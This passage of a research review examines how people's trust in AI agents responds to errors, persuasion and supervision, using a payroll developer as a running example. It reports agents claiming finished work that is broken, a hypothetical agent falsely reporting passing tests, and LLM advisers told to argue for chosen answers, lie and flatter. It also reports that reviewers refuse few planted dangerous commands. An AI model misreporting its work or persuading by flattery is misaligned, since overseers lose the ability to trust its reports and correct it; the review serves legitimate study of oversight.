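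Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar when they showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some useless answers that a parenting-advice chatbot had given to real users' questions. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install it is no help, but a person could have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the stranger kind of error, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so an odd mistake was a poor reason to give up on it.

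A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found a much weaker effect. In it, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which wasn't a significant difference.

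One possible explanation for the difference is that participants learned what the tool was bad at, since the pattern of errors was easy to spot in the diagram experiment. Their stated expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, even though their bids didn't. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. Perhaps people who follow AI are used to the idea that it can fail at simple things. If so, the effect of easy errors may fade as more people use agents at work.

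The number of errors mattered more than their difficulty, but less than it should have. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about expected winnings, and thought the tool would keep succeeding at the same rate, would bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Average bids therefore fell by 6 cents instead of 20. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor resolution. The bids may not reflect only trust in the tool, though, since participants had to write their own instructions for it and may have doubted their ability to do so.

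These experiments showed people every mistake, but at work people are more likely to notice errors on easy tasks. Maya will spot a miscounted table at once, but she could easily miss a subtle error in the overtime rule. She would then know mostly about the agent's easy errors, and she might conclude that it is careless with simple tasks and excellent at difficult ones.

### Whether human-likeness protects trust

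People often give human colleagues the benefit of the doubt, so they might also lose trust more slowly in a more human-like agent. De Visser and colleagues (2016) tested this with advisers that gradually became less reliable, and found that trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like than when it was a plain computer. But trusting an agent for longer while its work gets worse is a mistake, and this resilience can simply mean that people are slow to learn that the agent has become less reliable.

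Human-likeness can also make people trust an agent with the wrong tasks. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should solve a maths problem, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of the easy problems and 66% of the hard ones. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems.

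Half the participants used an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, while the rest used an anonymous "black box". After 60 choices, 34% of those with the human-like AI gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. Fewer people settled on the best policy with the human-like AI (55%) than with the black box (73%). Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a human-like AI encourages people to think of its ability as they would a person's, so if it beats humans at hard problems, they assume it must also beat humans at easy ones.

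So a human name and a friendly manner may make Maya slower to give up on the agent after an error, but also worse at judging which jobs to give it. The advisers in De Visser and colleagues' study and a 2023-era chatbot both differ greatly from a current coding agent, so the size of either effect today is unknown.

### Repeated failures and robots that notice them

An agent that keeps making the same mistake might seem either hopeless or predictable. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) compared repeated and varied failures in a robot. Each of 54 participants solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed on the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding the piece. For 18 participants, the robot failed the same way all three times,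 while the other 36 saw each kind of failure once.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. After that, whether the failures were the same or varied made no significant difference to trust. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first, but this difference disappeared by the third failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that varied failures make a robot look generally unreliable, while a repeated failure suggests a single faulty part. This explanation is sensible and might still hold for trust, since only six people saw each kind of repeated failure.

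Predictability may matter more over longer periods. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals trusted an imperfect AI planning system more over time as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. If Maya notices that the agent always mishandles public holidays, she can check only those.

The robot's awareness of its failures had a clearer effect. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing. Sometimes it named the failure, apologised and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece itself. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, both kinds of acknowledgement led to higher trust than silence, with no significant difference between them. Neither helped after it froze,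 perhaps because many people had taken the pause for normal processing. Since every acknowledgement included an apology, the experiment can't separate the effect of noticing a failure from that of apologising for it.

Silence also left some participants unsure whose mistake it was. One said of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Maya could have the same doubt about an overtime rule she only half remembers, especially if the agent sounds confident in its report.

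The robot's worst failures happened in plain view, so people learned little new when it admitted them. A coding agent's failures are often hidden in its work, so when it admits one, Maya may count a failure she would otherwise have missed. For example, two agents might each be right 90% of the time. One reports all its errors, while the other doesn't notice its own, and Maya finds a fifth of them. With the weights used earlier, her trust settles at 0.75 for the agent that reports its errors and 0.94 for the one that doesn't.

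## Whether people can tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers showed participants how each attempt had turned out. At work, people often don't get this feedback, and an agent submits the same kind of report with a faulty payroll fix as with a good one.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in that position can still tell a good AI adviser from a bad one. Participants discussed puzzles with a chatbot rather than working alongside an agent, but the researchers could control exactly how often the chatbot was right.

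### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and many had counterintuitive answers. One was which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). People got about half of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

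Participants then discussed five of these questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. Of the first four, they had confidently got two right and two wrong. The adviser was usually a language model, with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to lie. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer all four times, twice or never. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. After each conversation they answered the question again, and some of them then saw the correct answer.

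On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers measured how often people switched to the adviser's answer and whether this depended on its record on the first four questions.

| Share who switched on the last question | Saw correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
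| Experiment 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments used 123 and 128 psychology students at a US university. The last question was one they had been unsure about. They followed the always-right adviser more than the always-wrong one only when they received feedback.

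Experiment 3, a harder test, randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. The last question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer to it. The adviser's record again mattered only to people who had received feedback. The 38% and 48% in the table aren't significantly different. Well-founded trust can still do harm, since the 67% in the table had seen their adviser get four out of four right before it talked them out of a correct answer.

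About half of the students in Experiment 3 got only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people may have just learned how reliable the adviser was, without building any special trust through conversation. Conversation made both reliable and unreliable advisers more persuasive.

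Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 263 decision-makers from an online panel of US adults, all of whom received feedback. Across all five questions, the decision-makers ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, and they rated the AI as more reliable. But the human advisers were other participants assigned an answer to defend, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A colleague advising on a subject they know, such as payroll, would probably do better against an AI than a stranger defending an answer to a physics puzzle.

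### High from the start

People relied heavily on the AI adviser from the start, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved itself. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded people in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them. After four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which wasn't a significant increase. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser persuaded participants in 56% of disagreements on the first question and 35% on the fourth, as they kept finding out that it had misled them.

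The researchers conclude that people lose trust in language models more than they gain it. Experiment 3 fits this less well, because 67% of people followed the always-right adviser if they had seen that it was right, compared with 38% if they hadn't. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. People who are already sure of their own answer may need to see an adviser's record of correct answers before they change their minds.

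People also gave up on bad advisers more slowly than they should have. If successes and failures count equally, the Beta model gives a trust value of 0.17 after four failures and no successes. In Experiment 1, 61% still switched to the always-wrong adviser's answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their original answers, but the actual rate was significantly higher. An adviser that is always wrong is very useful when there are only two possible answers, provided people do the opposite of what it recommends.

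### Why conversation is a poor guide

If an agent gives a fluent, confident explanation with 90% of its correct fixes and 90% of its faulty ones, reading one should not change how sure Maya is that a fix is correct. To judge the fix, she needs a sign that appears more often with good work than with bad work.

Conversations in the experiments contained some signs of this kind, but people could use them only when they already knew a lot. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't explain its success, and found that the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Arguing for the truth raised the AI's success rate by about one percentage point for someone who had been 50% confident in their original answer, and by about 17 points for someone who had been 90% confident. People mostly ask for help with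 things they are unsure about, where arguing for the truth made the least difference.

People could resist a false argument without becoming less willing to follow the adviser later. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, people received no feedback, and the AI persuaded those who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those with the always-wrong adviser were no less likely to follow it on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Maya could easily reject a strange change to an overtime rule and still accept the next ten changes as readily as before.

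Some of what makes an adviser persuasive has nothing to do with accuracy. The researchers used another language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI disagreed with someone, its odds of persuading them were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them, and about 2.5 times as high if it did so in its first message. Flattery may not have caused this, because the researchers didn't assign it at random and the AI may have complimented people who were already changing their minds. Flattery also isn't essential, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive when it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

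People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points per standard deviation on a questionnaire. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability weren't. But few participants described their knowledge as advanced, so this is weak evidence about whether an experienced developer would spot a bad argument about code.

Feedback can help people correct for misleading signs of reliability. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was in each answer, guessed whether the answer was correct, and then found out immediately. They learned to adjust for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when it was more confident.

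### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Some earlier experiments seem to contradict the finding that people need feedback. They used a judge-advisor system, in which a person answers a question, hears advice and then gives a final answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form opinions of their advisers, who may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. As Jones and colleagues describe that work, participants guessed the dates of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the correct dates. This isn't so surprising, since people can recognize that some dates are wrong, such as 1450 for the US Constitution, without knowing the right ones.

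People can also tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones when the answers give fewer clues. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Two of their four virtual advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Over hundreds of rounds, people trusted the accurate advisers more and moved further towards their answers. Receiving feedback made no significant difference, but the experiment could have been too small to detect one.

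They could have managed this by noticing how often each adviser agreed with them. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. On a question with two possible answers, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Participants in the dots experiment were right about 71% of the time, so an 80% accurate adviser would agree with them on 62.6% of questions and a 60% accurate one on 54.2%. The 20-point gap in accuracy becomes a gap of only about 8 points in agreement. To tell the advisers apart equally well, someone judging them only by agreement would need nearly seven times as many questions as someone who saw the correct answers.

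If the person is only guessing, their accuracy *a* is 50% and every adviser agrees with them half the time, however accurate the adviser is. Participants in the puzzle experiments were roughly in this position. Jones and colleagues also made every adviser agree with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions, so agreement couldn't have helped anyone tell a good adviser from a bad one.

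People can judge an adviser better from agreement if they give it more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that this is part of how their participants recognised good advisers, and Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge a machine-learning model in a similar way when they have no information about its performance. But this works only if people tend to be right when they feel sure. On the puzzles, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

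Agreement is also misleading when a person and an adviser make the same mistakes. In a second dots experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung created one adviser that was 80% accurate but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, and another that was 60% accurate but agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, people based their trust ratings on agreement and ignored accuracy. With feedback, they gave accuracy more weight but still trusted an adviser somewhat more for agreeing with them.

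Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one on questions about historical dates. People who had received feedback picked the accurate adviser 83% of the time. Those who hadn't were split almost evenly, and some always chose the agreeable one. People can still learn something about an adviser's accuracy without feedback, but they are much worse at it, and what they can learn depends on having a decent answer of their own.

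In these experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard any advice. Maya usually doesn't have an answer of her own, because she gives the payroll fault to the agent so that she doesn't have to work it out herself. If she reads the agent's explanation first and then agrees with it, it may just have persuaded her. An agent that tends to go along with her suggestions would also look more reliable than it is. She needs evidence from somewhere other than the agent, such as her own independent solutions to a few of the tasks or the results of running the code on last month's payroll.

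### Adjusting to the stakes

People's descriptions of their own behaviour are more encouraging. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from ChatGPT. About half said their trust hadn't changed, while 31% described a significant loss. Of the respondents, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Many described checking more carefully when a mistake would matter, such as in a university essay. One respondent said they trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if the answer had to be correct.

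Ryser and colleagues interpret this as calibrated trust, but calibration also requires estimating the AI's reliability, *r*. The puzzle experiments tested whether people can do that. The people here are responding to *L*, the loss from a missed error in the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile. That is sensible, and they can often estimate *L* without knowing anything about the AI. Someone could check every important answer and skip every trivial one while being completely wrong about how often the AI makes mistakes.

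The survey respondents also had no way to report errors they had missed. Fourteen percent weren't sure whether they had ever received a false statement of this kind. At least two seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Others contradicted themselves, saying they verified everything but also accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues recommend comparing such answers with chat logs. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with so many people saying they always check.

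Wanting to sound careful may explain some of the gap between what people said and what they did, but it can't explain all of it. In Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, though 61% of them had just taken its advice. They had little reason to admit that it was unreliable, since doing so made them look worse. In Experiment 2, people without feedback correctly reported that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, yet they had followed both equally.

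One likely reason is that people can rate an adviser by looking back over all five conversations, but to decide on an answer they have to weigh a detailed argument against their own opinion. If that opinion is little more than a guess, even a poor adviser may seem worth following. Asking for a rating may also raise doubts that people wouldn't otherwise have had. A questionnaire could therefore show that Maya's team has noticed an agent's mistakes, but not whether anyone has changed how they use it.

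Self-reports aren't always a better guide than behaviour, though. In the second dots experiment, people without feedback said they trusted the agreeable advisers, and they didn't report more trust in accurate ones. But when they revised their answers, they moved somewhat further towards the accurate advisers' answers.

People were also bad at working out why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). So people can learn from feedback that an agent is unreliable without learning whether they are dealing with a competence or an integrity violation.

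### From puzzles to payroll

Maya should do better than the students for several reasons. She works with the agent for months, whereas they had five short conversations in one session. They earned nothing for being right, while she has to deal with the consequences of a bad fix. She knows her payroll system better than most people know the physics of balloons. The advisers in the experiments were deliberately arguing for answers the researchers had chosen, and an agent that makes an honest mistake may not defend it as skilfully.

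There are also reasons to expect Maya to do worse than the students. They knew that they had one question to consider and that the adviser might be wrong about it, whereas Maya may not notice some of the decisions in the agent's finished work. An adviser that is always wrong should also be easier to detect than an agent that is wrong once in 50 tasks. If people without feedback can't tell 0% accuracy from 100%, they are unlikely to tell 98% from 99.5%, and that difference determined whether Maya's checks were worth doing.

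Software provides some feedback, since a program that crashes has failed whatever the agent's report says. But a wrong overtime rate doesn't cause a crash, and the agent may have written the tests that the code passes. When a payslip turns out to be wrong, several people and agents may have changed the code since the last correct one, so Maya may not know whose mistake it was. Jones and colleagues compared immediate, authoritative feedback on every answer with no feedback. Maya's situation is somewhere in between, and their experiments can't show how much feedback would be enough.

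## How closely people check coding agents at work

After three months, Maya's agent asks for her permission dozens of times a day to run tests, read a settings file or install a package. She read the first requests closely. Now she mostly presses Enter, and she is thinking of letting the agent act without asking.

Software development has more data on how closely people check AI agents' work than any other field, because coding tools and code-sharing sites record who approved what. Code is also easier to check than some other kinds of work. A programmer can run it to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal opinion may take as much expertise as writing one.

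### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. At the time of the study, the agent asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more while it was working. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working to the moment it stops.)

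Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. With experience, people let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Maya might let the agent edit and test freely but stop it when it opens the tax tables. Her supervision would then be better targeted, and she would lose little by the change.

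The less comfortable explanation is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on older automation and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. They attributed it to where people direct their attention, so even a conscientious person can be complacent. Maya fits the conditions well, since she assigned the payroll fault to the agent so that she could work on something else.

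The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against complacency than it seems, because it could come entirely from people running more sessions on automatic approval, without watching any of them more closely. Suppose people never interrupt sessions in which they approve each step, and interrupt a quarter of turns in automatic sessions. If all sessions are equally long, people interrupt 5% of turns overall when 20% of sessions are automatic, and 10% when 40% are. The Decoder, a technology news site, was also cautious, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

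Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The data cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so the most experienced users, who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026, were very heavy users and may have been relaxed about approvals from the start.

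Checking an agent less is sensible once it has a good enough record, so a fall in checking doesn't prove that people have become complacent. A more useful measure is the share of serious errors they still catch. If people are targeting their checks better, that share should hold steady or rise even as they approve more trivial steps without checking them. It should fall if they have become complacent, most sharply when they are busy. The best test would be to plant errors of known seriousness in the same developers' work early on and again months later. Nobody seems to have done this with developers on their own projects, but several studies come close to parts of it.

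### Whether people who delegate more get better results

Better-targeted supervision should produce good work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice's. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required both evidence, such as passing tests or saved code, and a judgment that the user had got what they wanted.

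The people who handed over more work per instruction also got better results, as skilled delegators would. But knowing a subject isn't the same as having used an agent for a long time, and a payroll expert could still grow complacent. The expertise rating also depended partly on whether users corrected the agent and what they asked it to verify, so some may have been rated as experts only because they supervised well.

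Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is roughly what calibrated trust should look like, although a model judged the successes here too.

However, supervision doesn't always increase with difficulty. Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. This may not be carelessness, since approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. But it means people tend to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

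### Reviews of finished code

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone else reviews before they are added to the project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub over seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

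These reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' later pull requests were also no smaller.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. However, trust could also lead reviewers to inspect less, because each inspection is less valuable when the agent is more reliable. The number of comments is also a doubtful measure of effort, because reviewers comment when they find faults. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that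 they had no measure of code quality.

Approvals were more closely related to how many agent pull requests a person had already reviewed than to the date, which counts against the idea that the code simply got better. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

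Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs that companies check code more closely after they adopt coding agents. They used records from 718 firms and compared those that adopted agents at different times. Adoption led to 23% more pull requests. Reviews also took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Both results could be true. A company's reviewers might comment heavily on agents' code at first, perhaps because it needs more correction, and comment less as the months go by. Chen and Stratton measured the effect on firms, which wouldn't show whether individual reviewers were checking less closely. Their results do suggest a reason reviewers might be tempted to check less. Agents increased the amount of code by 30%, but completed tasks rose by no more than 12% and possibly not at all, which Chen and Stratton attribute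 to a bottleneck in code review.

### Careful with code, casual with commands

Reading the code afterwards shows only part of what an agent does. While fixing the overtime rule, Maya's agent may ask to read a file of passwords or to send data to an outside service. Either step might leave no trace in the code she reviews.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about both kinds of check in August and September 2026. Most had used coding agents for about a year or more. The developers rated how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% did so often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

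| Group of developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice | 70% |
| Reported knowing of none | 43% |

Careful and less careful code reviewers didn't differ significantly in how carefully they checked an agent's actions. One likely reason is that a reviewer can return to code later, while a developer judging an action has to predict its effects before it happens, usually in the middle of other work. The two habits are still somewhat related, since developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

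The result for incidents is stranger, since knowing about a danger should make people more careful. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The reason could also be that people who approve carelessly run into more trouble. A warning email about the latest incident may do little to change what Maya's team approves.

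Developers give agents somewhat more freedom in some kinds of work than in others, as they should if they are targeting their supervision well. In testing, 53% gave agents a lot of autonomy, compared with 39% in security and compliance. But average differences between the 11 activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. This suggests that an agent's freedom depends a good deal on who supervises it. It doesn't show that developers ignore the stakes, because the remaining 70% of the variation may partly reflect how each developer matches freedom to the task.

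People who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. When developers stepped in, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

Developers had good reasons to check. In the survey, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, which would have helped them check such claims. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Like Maya ten minutes before the payroll run, they relied on work they didn't necessarily trust.

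There are also signs of the conditions for complacency. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's point about competing tasks, but the correlation was weak.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and people may misremember their habits or describe them too favorably. Wu and colleagues also surveyed each developer only once, so they can't show that anyone became less careful over time. Approving an action "without close review" isn't always a mistake. If the agent asks to run the same harmless test for the fiftieth time, Maya loses nothing by approving it at a glance.

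### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

The company was arguing for its own product, an automated check that would replace most of the approval requests, and it needed to show that people were bad at judging them. The 97% approval rate doesn't show that by itself, because it doesn't measure whether people refused the right requests. It also leaves out a lot of permissive behaviour, because a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

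The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything. A plan covers the whole task in one document, and users see it before the agent changes anything. They may reject one because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't prove that they read plans carefully. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which is reasonable if mistakes are easy to undo. Another said an agent's repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

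To test whether people would refuse a request they clearly should, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

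This is the most direct evidence of poor detection so far, and the decline looks like complacency or habituation. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no code or customers to lose. Maya would surely be more alert to a command that deleted her payroll records. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start. The study also took place within single sessions, while the usage data concern habits that people build up over hundreds of sessions.

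### What a glance is worth

Even if Maya does twice as well as the testers, her checks may not be worth much. By the earlier rule, a check is worth the expected loss multiplied by the share of errors it catches. The expected loss was $10 for an ordinary task by a 98% reliable agent and $20 for the request to alter a live database, while a proper check cost $5.

| Share of errors caught | Value of checking an ordinary task | Value of checking the database request |
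|---|---|---|
| 80% (the earlier assumption) | $8.00 | $16.00 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | $1.70 | $3.40 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $1.36 | $2.72 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $0.50 | $1.00 |

If a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, the testers' average, a $5 check on the ordinary task is worth $1.36. For the check to be worth $5, the reviewer would have to catch half of all errors, or a quarter for the database request. These amounts are only illustrative, because the testers were looking for one dangerous command, not for mistakes in overtime rules. Still, a reviewer has to be fairly attentive for a $5 check to be worth its cost.

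If Maya's time is worth $100 an hour, a five-second glance costs about 14 cents, not $5, and even a 5% chance of catching an error might justify that. But each request also breaks her concentration, and she may overestimate what her glances achieve. If she caught 80% of errors, the ones she missed would cost an average of $2 per task, but at 13.6% they cost $8.64. If she believes she is checking the agent's work, she may give it access to things she would otherwise have withheld.

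This is a reason to ask people about fewer, riskier steps, provided they then look harder at each one. People still need to do some checking, because a dangerous command is just as dangerous when nobody sees it.

### Feeling faster

Maya's decision to loosen her supervision will probably depend on whether the agent seems to be helping. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as reviewing code they hadn't written, very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. An agent can write code in a minute that takes its user an afternoon to check and correct, and people may not add up the time accurately.

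In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. According to METR (2026), the developers took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). They nevertheless believed AI had sped them up, and misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

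That result is now out of date, because the tools have improved a great deal. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers. Those who had also been in the first experiment finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR considers both unreliable and probably too low, since many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

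More recent results point to larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is good evidence that newer models help more than older ones, though the trial had no group working without AI.

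Developers who say that agents save them time are therefore more likely to be right now than they were in early 2025. It is unclear whether they have become better at judging how much time they save. As of May 2026, the only study METR knew of that had both measured AI's effect on developers' speed and asked the same developers to estimate it was its own from early 2025.

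## How deception by an agent changes trust and reliance

Suppose the agent reports that one of its payroll fixes passed every test, but when Maya reruns the tests, two fail. Until now she has treated its failures as honest mistakes. This could be another mistake, or the agent could have deceived her, and a deception should affect her trust differently than a mistake.

### Errors, false reports and lies

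An agent deceives Maya when it has the true test results but reports different ones so that she will accept the work. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, define deception between people as "intentional acts of deceit". In an honest error, the work is wrong but the report is sincere, as when the agent misunderstands an overtime rule and accurately describes the change it made. A report can also be false without any aim to mislead, for instance if the agent ran an old copy of the tests.

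Intent to deceive is hard to establish in a language model, but the pattern of its false reports gives some evidence. An agent that misreads test results should sometimes report failures that never happened. If every false report makes its work look better, carelessness is a less convincing explanation, though training could also have made the agent overly optimistic.

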